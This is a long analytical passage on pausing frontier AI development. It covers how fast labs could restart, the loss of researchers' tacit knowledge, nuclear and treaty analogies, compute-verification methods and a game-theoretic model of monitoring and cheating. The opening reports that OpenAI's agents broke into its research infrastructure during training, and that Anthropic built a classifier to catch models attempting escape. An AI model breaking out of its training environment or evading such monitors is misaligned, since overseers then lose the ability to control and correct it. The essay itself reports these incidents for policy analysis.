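On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service used for training after discovering that its agents had broken into its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on the newest models it planned to release. Most of the Astra-class training that ran between 20 July and 6 August was done to test the new safeguards.

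The restart took longer than the two-week pause. When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many Astra workloads were also waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety research moving first. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring also adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

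Anthropic paused only part of its work after the incidents it reported on 30 July. It stopped its riskier training environments for unreleased models for several weeks, along with some cyber tests. During the pause it built a classifier, a program that monitors the model for escape attempts during training. By 31 August most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still paused pending human review, and others pending a better version of the classifier.

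Neither company visibly lost ground. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the product of its largest training run so far, on 3 September, about six weeks after the shutdown (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and the best results yet in several kinds of computer work. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 within weeks of the UK institute's report on its predecessor (eWeek, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

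These releases are weaker evidence than they look. Much of the work on both models probably came before the pauses, so any lost time may appear only in later models. The two companies also paused during the same summer, and a delay that affected both would not change their ranking. Better evidence is that OpenAI's research staff ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since the company began counting in January 2025, though they also had much more compute than in 2025.

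When OpenAI restricted one model, its researchers soon found other uses for most of the chips, which kept the company productive. A pause that only bars training one class of model may therefore do little to slow research as a whole.

These cases don't show how a restart would go after a year or more. Both companies could choose when to resume, and neither had to convince a rival that it had stopped. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions to slow down. The pauses do suggest that the time needed to restart may depend more on safety checks than on machinery. A government in a hurry could waive the checks, but it would then resume with the same risks that led it to stop.

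### Insurance or preparation

Reserve capacity protects an honest state but also helps a dishonest one. The economist Thomas Schelling examined this problem in *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament*, a 1962 *Foreign Affairs* article. He imagined a world that had destroyed all its weapons. Countries would still know how to make them, so a serious crisis could start a race to rearm. If the first country to build a few nuclear weapons could stop its rival from building any, even a small head start would decide the outcome, and each government would have a reason to begin at the first rumour that the other had begun. If a small head start were worth little, both could safely wait. Whether disarmament is stable therefore depends on how a race to rearm would go, as well as on how few weapons are left.

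For AI, this is an argument for keeping reserves, because when both sides have them, neither gains much by moving first. If two equal countries have halted and one withdraws openly, its head start is the time the other needs to restart, provided the other responds at once. That is about a month if the other has kept its data centres running for customers, and more than a year if it has to build a gigawatt site.

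The argument is weaker for covert defection, where the head start also includes the time until the other side detects it. A reserve that can switch to training without visible signs could add months to that time. The visibility of a restart therefore matters as well as its speed. For example, an agreement could let data centres serve customers but fit them with equipment that prevents training. Removing the equipment might take only days, but inspectors would notice.

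Schelling's condition could still fail for two reasons. First, a few months' lead in AI might be decisive, particularly if it let one country disable the other's data centres by cyberattack. Spreading the reserve over many sites would help against physical attack, but less against an attack on software that all the sites share. Second, the reserves are unequal. If the United States and China could both restart in a month, the United States would do so with about seven times as many chips. American officials might regard that as insurance, but Chinese officials would have good reason to worry.

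The Soviet anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk, in northern Kazakhstan, shows how much production capacity a state can keep dormant. The Soviet Union built it in the 1980s, although it had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 and bans the production of such weapons. Stepnogorsk was a mobilisation plant, meant to stand by in peacetime and begin mass production if Moscow expected war. *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* (Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov, 1999) describes ten fermenters of 20,000 litres each and a capacity of about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in 220 days. A civilian enterprise on the same site served as the plant's cover.

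Even without a large stockpile of weapons, the Soviet Union could therefore be close to having one. Counting the finished weapons at Stepnogorsk would not have revealed the threat, just as counting newly trained models would not reveal a country's ability to resume training.

But Stepnogorsk would have been easier to judge from the inside than an AI reserve. Fermenters have many civilian uses, but the plant also had bunkers for filling and storing munitions, which a pesticide factory does not need. A data centre may use the same equipment to serve customers as it would for training. Inspectors would have to judge it by the work its chips do and by whether its owner keeps training data and a research team ready for a restart.

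## Keeping researchers and know-how through a pause

A research team is harder to keep in reserve than a data centre. The one-month estimate for rebuilding data and code assumes that the staff have stayed. If they had left, the company would first have to hire and train new people, and some of what the old staff knew might not be written down.

### Skill that nobody writes down

Explicit knowledge is information that people can put into words or symbols, and so can store and copy. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has written down, and perhaps nobody could, according to the definitions quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*. Riding a bicycle is the usual example of tacit knowledge, since most riders could not explain how they do it.

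*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that bomb design depends on tacit knowledge. If design work stopped and no new designers learned from the old ones, the world would in a limited sense have "uninvented" nuclear weapons. A country could still build them later, but it would have to repeat part of the original invention.

Mackenzie and Spinardi's evidence includes the early attempts to copy the American bomb, which they summarised for a newspaper the same year (*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*). In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the design. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full support, yet their copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. Britain also took longer than the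 original project, although several of its scientists had worked on it.

These delays don't measure tacit knowledge alone, because both countries also had to build an industry to produce plutonium. The interviews with American weapons designers are more direct evidence. By the 1990s, the designers simulated explosions with programs of up to a million lines, but they insisted that the programs did not replace human judgement. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and that number was falling. MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that a country willing to take shortcuts might still build a crude bomb fairly quickly.

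Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that make disarmament hard to reverse. That erosion is welcome if the aim is irreversibility, but a state that wants to be able to restart has to prevent it.

### What an AI company could lose

AI developers record much more of their work than bomb designers do. A saved model is the finished product, and a company can copy it exactly and run it years later. The training code and the records of past experiments also survive, so nobody would have to reinvent the models that existed when a pause began.

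A pause puts the skill of making better AI models at risk. A large training run can fail in many ways, and experienced staff recognise the signs early. But companies can turn some of this skill into software. In 2024, Meta reported 466 interruptions during 54 days of training for its Llama 3 models on about 16,000 chips. Staff had to step in substantially only three times, because automated systems handled the rest.

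Research judgement is harder to automate or record. Developers test most ideas on small models and have to guess which will work on large ones. Written records show which experiments a team ran, but often not why it rejected others. After a long pause, even researchers who stayed would face unfamiliar chips and networks, and some of their experience would no longer apply.

AI know-how seems easier to recreate than bomb design. Rivals followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with their own within months, while the first Soviet bomb came four years after the American one. But those rivals had experienced teams already at work. A team that had disbanded two years earlier would probably be slower, though no example shows how much slower.

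### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

The closest historical case is a pause in nuclear testing. On 22 August 1958, President Eisenhower announced that the United States would suspend nuclear tests for a year from 31 October while it negotiated a ban. The Soviet Union made its last test before the pause on 3 November, and neither superpower tested again for almost three years. At the end of 1959, the United States declared itself free to resume but promised to give notice first, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, pledged not to test unless Western countries did.

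*An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985) is a history of the pause in nuclear testing by William Ogle, a physicist who had taken part in American tests since 1945. Four colleagues finished the book after he died. On the day he announced the pause, Eisenhower wrote to the heads of the weapons laboratories that their staff must continue with their "current vigor and devotion". Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, planned for a short pause but warned that after a couple of years the laboratory's purpose would no longer be obvious.

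The laboratories did related work during the pause. Livermore, the other design laboratory, expanded Plowshare, a programme to use nuclear explosions for jobs such as digging harbours. Some of its scientists also studied how to detect secret underground tests, and others worked on fusion and a nuclear-powered ramjet. This work kept together most of the people needed for underground testing.

The organisation for testing in the Pacific had no such work. On the advice of a study group, the government disbanded, effective 31 August 1959, the scientific group that had run overseas tests for over ten years. The Army's contingent at the Eniwetok test site fell from 1,000 people to 20 in about a year, as a contractor took over its duties. Officials wanted to save money and assumed that any future agreement would forbid atmospheric tests. Ogle thought closing the scientific group was possibly the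 most damaging decision of the pause. The military staff who remained no longer had a channel to the laboratories and lost touch with what the experimenters needed.

The Soviet Union announced on 31 August 1961 that it would resume testing, and exploded its first bomb the next day. It carried out 45 tests in 65 days, a pace that required long preparation. The times to the first successful test of each kind differed greatly:

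| Programme | During the pause | First success, counted from 1 September 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet tests | secret preparation | same day |
| US underground tests | staff kept on related work | 2 weeks |
| US atmospheric series in the Pacific | test group disbanded, site run down | nearly 8 months |
| US high-altitude tests | the same | about 10 months |

Ogle's editors concluded that a country can respond quickly only if it keeps essential people and equipment busy with closely related, useful work. They also noted that the fast underground response owed more to luck than to planning. Livermore had argued in 1959 that staying ready to test within 90 days would waste effort and money. Readiness fell sharply at first and then recovered as the laboratories regrouped, so the United States would have responded more slowly if the Soviet Union had resumed testing a year earlier.

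Lost skill explains only part of the eight months. Kennedy hesitated over the political consequences of fallout and did not authorise the atmospheric series until 24 April 1962. The United States also had to arrange the use of Christmas Island, which Britain controlled. Ogle doubted that the series would have started sooner if Eniwetok had stayed in working order.

The high-altitude tests went badly. One missile broke up about a minute after launch, another burned on its pad and contaminated the pad with plutonium, and a test called Bluegill succeeded only on the fourth attempt. These failures are weak evidence of lost skill, because the experienced team was still intact in 1958, when both of the main high-altitude tests exploded in the wrong place.

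Overconfidence was a less visible problem. During the pause, designers approved some new weapons without testing them. Most of those tested in the Pacific in 1962 worked well, but later underground tests revealed serious faults in other designs. Robert Thorn, the deputy director of Los Alamos, told Congress in 1985 that designers had trusted their theories and computer programs too much. Thorn was arguing against a test ban, so he had reason to stress the failures. Still, AI researchers who spent two years refining untested methods could make the same mistake, and a government might then overestimate how fast it could recover.

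The Soviet Union combined the two kinds of defection, preparing in secret and then withdrawing openly. It set off no secret explosions, so a system built to detect them gave no warning. Similarly, a system that detects only large training runs would miss a state assembling a team and preparing data.

### The safeguards of 1963

Two years later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban all nuclear tests except underground ones. The American military chiefs made their support conditional on four safeguards, which the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* sets out. The United States would keep testing underground, keep its laboratories strong, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests "promptly", and improve its ability to detect violations.

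The safeguard on laboratories called for facilities and research that would "attract, retain, and insure the continued application of our human scientific resources". To do this, according to a Defense Department letter reprinted in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *AEC Supplemental Authorizing Legislation, Fiscal Year 1964* (1963), the laboratories would have modern equipment and broad research programmes, and their staff would get training and sabbatical leave.

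The letter also set targets for how soon after a decision the United States should be able to resume atmospheric tests: about two months for weapons already in its stockpile, three for new designs, and six for tests of how explosions affect equipment. In a letter dated 10 September 1963, President Kennedy promised "a posture of readiness to resume testing" and strong laboratories, but gave no deadlines (Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views*). The Senate approved the treaty two weeks later by 80 votes to 19.

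Representative Craig Hosmer estimated that the safeguards for maintaining readiness would need about $1 billion in investment and $250 million a year to run. The bill before the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that October covered $17.9 million of this, mostly for laboratory buildings, with $255,000 of it for a bigger cafeteria at Livermore.

The safeguards that gave people regular work lasted longest. Underground tests continued until 1992, and the laboratories survived. The programme for resuming atmospheric tests had special aircraft and held realistic exercises, but it had effectively ended by 1975, when the Air Force withdrew its support. In January 1976, President Ford dropped the word "promptly" from the readiness pledge, and in 1993 Congress barred spending on the ability to test in the atmosphere. A government that promises to stay ready to restart AI development should expect similar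 pressure on the budget once a pause seems stable.

The same 1993 law created a programme to preserve the "core intellectual and technical competencies" of weapons design without tests. The laboratories got some of the world's best computers and experimental machines. Nearly two decades later, the National Academies' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) noted that most of the recent reports still rated the workforce highly but raised concerns about its future. Challenging substitute work can therefore preserve much of a skilled workforce for many years, although without full tests it is hard to know how much of the original skill is left.

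### German submarine design under the Versailles ban

The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to build or buy submarines after the First World War. In 1922 German shipbuilders set up a design firm in the Netherlands, Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw, with secret support from the German navy. The firm designed submarines for foreign customers, including Turkey, Finland and Spain, and Germans helped test them. A small boat built in Finland became the model for Germany's first new class of submarines.

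On 18 June 1935 Britain and Germany signed a naval agreement that allowed Germany to have submarines again. The German navy commissioned its first new boat, U-1, 11 days later. The shipyard had collected the parts in secret and launched the boat before the signing.

The Dutch firm preserved skills by using them on real boats for paying customers. An AI developer could try the same through a foreign subsidiary or a partner in a country outside the agreement. Inspectors who checked only domestic laboratories would miss the team working abroad. But training a frontier model there would still require many chips, which are easier to find than a design office.

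### Who would leave during a pause

AI companies lose many staff even without a pause. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits stayed for at least two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. At OpenAI's rate, a company that hired nobody during a two-year pause might lose about a third of its newer staff.

These figures probably overstate the loss to the country, because many people who leave one laboratory join another. But they come from a period when every company was racing ahead, and ambitious researchers might leave sooner if a pause stopped the work they joined to do.

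Where departing researchers went would matter as much as how many left. Of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, according to researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. If such people lost their jobs because of an American ban on capability research, more of them might return to China. They would bring Chinese developers tacit knowledge that distillation cannot supply, just as the United States stopped such research. Catch-up time would then be shorter than estimates based on today's migration pattern.

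China already has a large base of AI talent. Researchers at the Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of the people behind DeepSeek's papers had never left China to study or work. China also tries to keep its experts from leaving or revealing what they know. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travel to the United States. Such limits protect Chinese know-how, but they reduce what Chinese researchers can learn abroad and make it harder for foreign governments to hear of a secret project from someone who worked on it.

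### Safety work or a ban on research

The Institute for Progress proposes a version of pacing that would move researchers to safety work and applications. This resembles what Livermore did during the test moratorium. Safety researchers still train and examine advanced models, so many of their skills would stay current.

But related work preserves only the skills it uses. Underground testing kept American bomb designers in practice for decades but did little for the crews and organisation needed to test in the atmosphere. Safety work on existing models might keep researchers practised at testing and adjusting them, while the few people who know how to train a much larger model from scratch fell out of practice. A government that wanted a fast restart would need to keep that group together deliberately.

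*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes the opposite approach. Their draft agreement would forbid research that advances AI towards superintelligence, and officials would enforce this partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Since the halt might last decades, the relevant skills would lapse in every country that complied. That would slow both anyone who later tried to break out and the response to them.

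The effect on safety depends on whether both the leader and the follower lose their skills. Suppose that two years into a pause, the follower needs 5.7 months to catch up, as in Gan's simulation, and the leader needs two months to restart. Suppose also that a country that has disbanded its research team needs three extra months to rebuild it and makes no progress during that time.

| Research teams | Follower's catch-up time | Leader's restart time | Response window |
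|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep them | 5.7 months | 2 months | 3.7 months |
| Both disband them | 8.7 months | 5 months | 3.7 months |
| Only the leader disbands | 5.7 months | 5 months | 0.7 months |
| Only the follower disbands | 8.7 months | 2 months | 6.7 months |

The three months are a made-up figure, but the pattern holds for any figure. If both sides disband their teams, the losses cancel out, but if the follower secretly keeps its team, the leader loses most of its window. A research ban is therefore risky unless each side can check what the other's researchers are doing. The leader can avoid that danger by reassigning staff to safety work, but a follower can do the same and would be equally ready to restart.

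The two approaches also suit different lengths of pause. Skills would fade little in a year or two, so a research ban that short would bring few benefits and might drive researchers abroad. Over decades, most of today's experts would retire, and a country could preserve their skills only by training successors. A compromise is to permit limited practice. In 1978 the Carter administration decided that any comprehensive nuclear test ban should be temporary and allow very small explosions, partly to preserve design skills. The draft by Scher and colleagues permits small training runs, but its research ban would limit what anyone could learn from them.

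### If AI does the research

All this matters less if AI systems can replace the researchers. A stored model keeps its skills for years, and a company can run thousands of copies of it on the day work restarts.

The evidence for this is strong in programming and weaker elsewhere. The Institute for Progress reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, has doubled about every seven months. In one open-ended safety project, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers given similar time achieved 23%. Using a simple model, the research organisation METR estimates that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, and leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028.

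Researchers still matter for now. The institute found the evidence less clear for research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth trying. Epoch AI's tests also showed no acceleration in overall AI progress as of August 2026. If the last few tasks still need experts, those experts limit the speed of the whole programme, and losing them would set it back.

Full automation of research would help both sides restart. The leader could lose much of its staff and still return to full speed quickly, so restart time would depend mainly on chips, power and safety checks. The follower could do without experts it had never managed to train or hire, so it would catch up faster, particularly if it stole the leader's best model and gained the same artificial researchers.

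The American advantage in chips would then matter more, because AI systems that do research need computing power to run, in addition to what their experiments use. If China openly withdrew from the pause, this advantage would help the United States regain its lead once it restarted development. A covert programme would have to divide its few hidden chips between the AI researchers and their experiments.

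But a covert programme would also need fewer people. Interviews and whistleblowers work best when a secret project employs hundreds of scientists. If a dozen people could supervise thousands of AI systems doing the research, detection could take longer even as catch-up time shrank.

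## Detecting a defection and deciding to answer it

Finding a small secret programme is only the first step in answering it. Analysts must then judge whether the signs matter, leaders must decide what to do, and companies must return to full-speed work. These steps all use up the same response window, and at the end of it the betrayed government must still prefer racing to waiting.

### The standard American officials used for START

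In 1989, American officials were negotiating START, the treaty that limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. Gan notes that a government assessment that May separated the tasks of collecting information, evaluating the strategic significance of any cheating, and having countermeasures ready in time.

A month later, President George H. W. Bush's national security adviser gave him a paper, *Meeting With the National Security Council* (Scowcroft, 1989), that described two standards of verification. "Political" verification is meant to catch as much cheating as possible, almost regardless of cost. "Effective" verification is meant to discover militarily significant cheating in time to respond, even if smaller violations escape. Hiding 500 weapons would probably change little if each side had 10,000, but it could matter a great deal if each side had 1,000.

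According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States has generally considered a treaty effectively verifiable if it could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. The safety condition for AI restraint is almost the same, with catch-up time setting the deadline for detection and response.

According to Scowcroft's paper, the hardest part of this standard was deciding which violations are significant. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were best placed to decide this but had "evidenced great difficulty" with such judgements. The task is even harder for AI, because analysts can estimate how many warheads a hidden missile carries, but the value of a hidden training run depends on what the model turns out to be able to do.

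The treaty signed in 1991 relied on several overlapping methods to detect violations. The Federation of American Scientists' *START* (1991) lists data exchanges, twelve types of inspections and exhibitions, and continuous monitoring at the plants that assembled mobile missiles. These supplemented each side's own satellites and other intelligence.

### How inspectors could monitor AI development

Proposals for monitoring AI also combine methods, because each one misses something. The simplest method is to count chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Governments could start this immediately if they granted access. START negotiators had a similar idea of fencing off missile factories and counting the missiles that came out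 of the gate.

Chips could also report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay would show how far away it could be at most. If a reply arrives ten milliseconds after the server sends its signal, the chip is at most 1,500 km away, because no signal travels faster than light. But each chip signs its replies with a secret digital key, and a government that extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Scher and Thiergart therefore think this method needs more tamper-resistant chips.

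Inspectors can count declared chips to check whether any have gone missing, but they need the right to visit suspect sites, and need to know where to look, to find chips that a country never declared. Scher and Thiergart expect secret data centres to be hard to find, so they prefer to track chips from the few factories that make them. Developers are also getting better at training one model across many sites, so even a site with 5,000 chips might need monitoring.

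Workload checks are meant to detect secret training on chips that inspectors already know about. In one version, a data centre keeps a log of everything its chips do, and inspectors re-run a random sample of the jobs to check that the log is accurate. If they re-run one job in 10,000 and a secret project needs 1,000 false entries a day, they would catch a false entry after ten days on average. The check works only if the log covers all the chips' time and the inspectors can recognise training when they see it.

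Another version restricts the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange large updates, while a chip that serves customers mostly sends text. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. If a group could send only ten megabytes a second, a one-terabyte update to a large model would take more than a day to send. This would require only small changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not need to see any code. But training methods that exchange updates less often would weaken the limit.

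National intelligence and insiders can reveal what these checks miss. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues think satellites and spies can show a country's activities in broad terms, such as its investment in chips and power, but cannot reliably show what its computers are doing. Interviews and whistleblower programmes can reveal almost any kind of breach if someone who knows about it is willing to talk.

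The times below are rough inferences from how each method works, since no country has tried these methods on a rival's AI programme.

| Method | What it can find | Likely time to a finding | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | declared chips that go missing | days with cameras, otherwise until the next visit | inspections possible now; secure location reports need new hardware |
| Visits to suspect sites | undeclared data centres | days after a good tip, or months if the host resists | possible now with access rights |
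| Workload checks | training on declared chips | days to weeks | needs years of development |
| National intelligence | construction, power use, purchases | days for visible building, unpredictable for hidden work | in use now |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | any breach that insiders know about | unpredictable | long precedent, possible now |

Harack and colleagues conclude that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. Their preferred scheme needs verification hardware in data centres and a shared facility that both sides trust to run confidential checks. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one type of secure monitoring processor in less than two years and add it to existing chips.

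Monitoring will probably detect the most visible cheating fastest. If China diverted chips from a declared site, cameras might show it the same day. If it had kept 0.5% of the world's AI compute undeclared from the start, as the AI Futures Project thinks possible, detection would depend on tips, intelligence gathering and luck. It is therefore more realistic to treat detection as a probability than as a fixed delay.

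### Gan's agreement game

Gan does this in a simple game between a leader and a follower that are considering a 36-month pause. The leader proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring in advance, and each then chooses whether to pause or secretly advance. If only one advances, monitoring may reveal this before the response window closes, and the other country can then restart or keep waiting.

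Each country values its survival at 1 and sole control of the strategic position at 4. If both pause or both advance, each gets half the control, worth 2. If one advances and the other doesn't respond, the one that advances gets all the control. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do.

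| Outcome for a country | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Value if it does | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 90% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances and the other never answers | 80% | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 60% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 80% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Each payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe times the value, minus the cost. For example, when both pause, each gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5.

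Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Advancing gives a country 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the other pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the other advances. Both countries therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would each get if both paused.

Gan chose these payoffs to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them. There is no evidence on how much a government values strategic control compared with survival, so the dates that follow are not forecasts of how long a real agreement would last.

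### How much monitoring deters cheating

Let m be the average number of findings per month that monitoring produces when a country is cheating, and let w be the length of the response window in months. If findings arrive at random, the chance that none arrives within the window is e^(−mw). If none arrives, the cheater gets 3.2. Otherwise the other side restarts, and the cheater gets 1.0 from the race that follows.

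A country will comply if cheating pays no more on average than the 2.5 it gets from pausing:

e^(−mw) · 3.2 + (1 − e^(−mw)) · 1.0 ≤ 2.5

Subtracting 1.0 from both sides gives e^(−mw) · 2.2 ≤ 1.5, and taking logarithms gives the minimum level of monitoring:

m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln(2.2 / 1.5) ≈ 0.383

The number ξ measures how tempting it is to cheat. It rises with the payoff from an unanswered breakout and falls as cooperation becomes more valuable. With a 12-month window, the monitoring rate m must be at least 0.032 findings a month, and halving the window doubles the monitoring both countries need.

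Monitoring also costs money, which limits how much of it governments will accept. Gan sets the cost to each country at 27m, where m is the number of findings a month. A pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will sign if m is above about 0.056.

The agreement works only if both parties will pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. The most monitoring they will pay for is just enough when the window is 0.383 / 0.0556, or about 6.89 months. With a shorter window, the monitoring needed costs more than the agreement is worth.

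Findings from independent sources add together, so several weak sources can make up a useful system. If each person in a secret project has a 0.1% chance per month of giving the other side a convincing warning, a project with 300 people would produce about 0.3 findings a month, nearly ten times what deterrence requires at the start of a pause. A project with 12 people would produce 0.012, which is too few. If AI systems take over most research and projects need fewer people, other detection methods will have to make up the difference.

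### When the agreement stops working

The follower's catch-up time falls during a pause because chip stocks keep growing. In Gan's model, it drops below 6.89 months at month 18.9, so the agreement fails at that point.

That date assumes the leader can restart instantly. Restart time comes out of the response window, so with a two-month restart the catch-up time has to be at least 8.89 months, and the agreement works only until month 10.9. The cost of monitoring matters even more:

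| Cost of monitoring | Instant restart | One-month restart | Two-month restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | month 31.8 | month 30.6 | month 25.4 |
| Gan's main case | month 18.9 | month 14.8 | month 10.9 |
| Double | never works | never works | never works |

The 31.8-month figure reflects the planned end of the pause. After that, the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up.

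Time spent deciding shortens the period in which the agreement works, just as time spent restarting does. If the leader's government argued for a month before ordering a two-month restart, the agreement would work only until about month seven. If the leader had to spend about five months fitting out empty data centres, the agreement would fail within the first month. How long the agreement works therefore depends heavily on preparations that the leader can make without the follower's consent.

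The dates also assume that the follower's own research equals what the leader could do with 1.7% of its compute. With an instant restart, the agreement would work only until month 8.0 if that figure were 7%, and only until month 2.5 if it were 18%. If China uses its 11% to 14% of American compute about as well as American companies do, the agreement would then fail between months 2.5 and 8.0. With a two-month restart, it would barely work on the first day in the 7% case and would never work in the 18% case. A pause between the United States and China might therefore need monitoring that costs less than Gan's main figure before it could start.

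Unequal stakes also change how long the agreement lasts. If the leader expected to win 55% of the control in a race instead of half, the agreement would last only until month 10.8. The follower would have less to gain from cooperating, so it would be more tempted to cheat and less willing to pay for monitoring. If the leader expected only 45%, the agreement would last until month 25.7.

The follower also has to worry about cheating by the leader. In Gan's main case, the follower has a fixed 12 months to respond. But the leader's chip stock also grows, and if a secret advance equal to 12 months of full-speed progress were decisive, the agreement would last only until month 12.4. Monitoring only the follower would miss this danger.

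### Deterrence can work while detection usually fails

With a 12-month window, the minimum level of monitoring has only a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time. That is enough to deter cheating in Gan's example because a cheater gets 1.0 if caught and 3.2 if not, which at those odds averages to the same 2.5 it would get by complying.

At this level of monitoring, a finding of cheating takes about 31 months on average, far longer than the 12-month window, so a government that cheated would succeed 68% of the time. The agreement deters a rival that calculates as Gan assumes, but it usually fails the safety condition. A rival might still cheat because it overestimates its secrecy, values control more than the model assumes, or does not believe that AI is dangerous.

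A cautious government would want a better chance of detection. To reduce the chance of a successful breakout to 10%, monitoring would have to produce 0.19 findings a month, six times the minimum for deterrence. Each country would lose about 5.2 from that much monitoring, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. In this example, the most monitoring both would accept is enough to deter cheating, but it gives only a 49% chance of timely detection at the start of the pause.

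Even with monitoring, both countries will race if each expects the other to cheat. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that pauses while its rival advances has a 32% chance of finding out and getting a payoff of 1.0, and a 68% chance of getting 0.6. Its expected payoff is about 0.73, compared with 1.0 for racing from the start. Mutual racing is an equilibrium because neither country can do better by changing its choice alone.

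Monitoring in effect turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which the outcome is stable if both sides pause or if both race. Governments would still need some reason to expect each other to comply, such as a record of keeping smaller promises, before relying on the better outcome of a mutual pause.

### Whether the betrayed country would restart

All of this assumes that a country will restart if it catches its rival cheating. By then it has already spent the money for monitoring, so it will restart only if racing is worth more than waiting. In Gan's main case, racing is worth 1.0 and waiting 0.6, so the threat to restart is credible.

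The condition can be written as a comparison between the control that the country would recover and what it would pay to recover it:

(1 − p₂) · χZ > (c − d) + (p₂ − p₁) · Y

Here p₂ is the chance of catastrophe if both countries race, and p₁ is the chance if only one advances. Z is the value of control, and χ is the country's share of it in a race. Y is the value of survival, c is the cost of developing AI, and d is the cost of pausing. In the main case, the left side is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The right side is 0.8, with 0.6 from the extra development cost and 0.2 from the extra danger.

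With everything else unchanged, the inequality fails once the chance of catastrophe in a race exceeds about 53%. At 80%, racing would be worth −0.2 and waiting still 0.6, so the betrayed country would rather lose its position than join the race. A rival that understood this could cheat without fearing detection, so no amount of monitoring would deter it.

The game uses much lower risks than Gan's simulations of AI development, in which an immediate race has an 80% chance of catastrophe. When Gan puts the simulated risks into the game, the leader's threat to restart is not credible at the start of the pause. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. The agreement then works until month 10.4, when the shrinking window makes monitoring too expensive. For the first six months, the countries would need another reason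 to comply.

Lower risks cause the opposite problem. If full-speed development by the leader alone had a 25% chance of catastrophe, a race would have a 28% chance. The threat to restart would be credible from the first day, but avoiding a race would be worth less, so the countries would pay less for monitoring. The agreement would work only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring cost half as much. This kind of agreement therefore works best when governments are worried enough to pay for monitoring but would still race if betrayed.

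How credibly a government can threaten to start a race depends on what it believes about the danger. A leader that has publicly argued that a race would probably kill everyone has weakened its threat to start one. A government that doubts the danger can make the threat easily but has less reason to want a pause.

The game exaggerates this problem by allowing only two responses. A real government could resume part of its development, impose sanctions or sabotage the secret programme. Gan also assumes that a cheater cannot stop, so a finding can never bring it back into compliance, which is what Heinonen hoped a finding would do with Iran. If a caught cheater could stop, a finding would be more useful, and the betrayed country would not have to choose between racing and giving up its position.

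### False alarms and ambiguous findings

In Gan's game, every finding is true and both countries know it, but real monitoring would produce mistakes. For example, a missing shipment of chips might be an accounting error, and an unexplained burst of computing might be a badly logged customer job.

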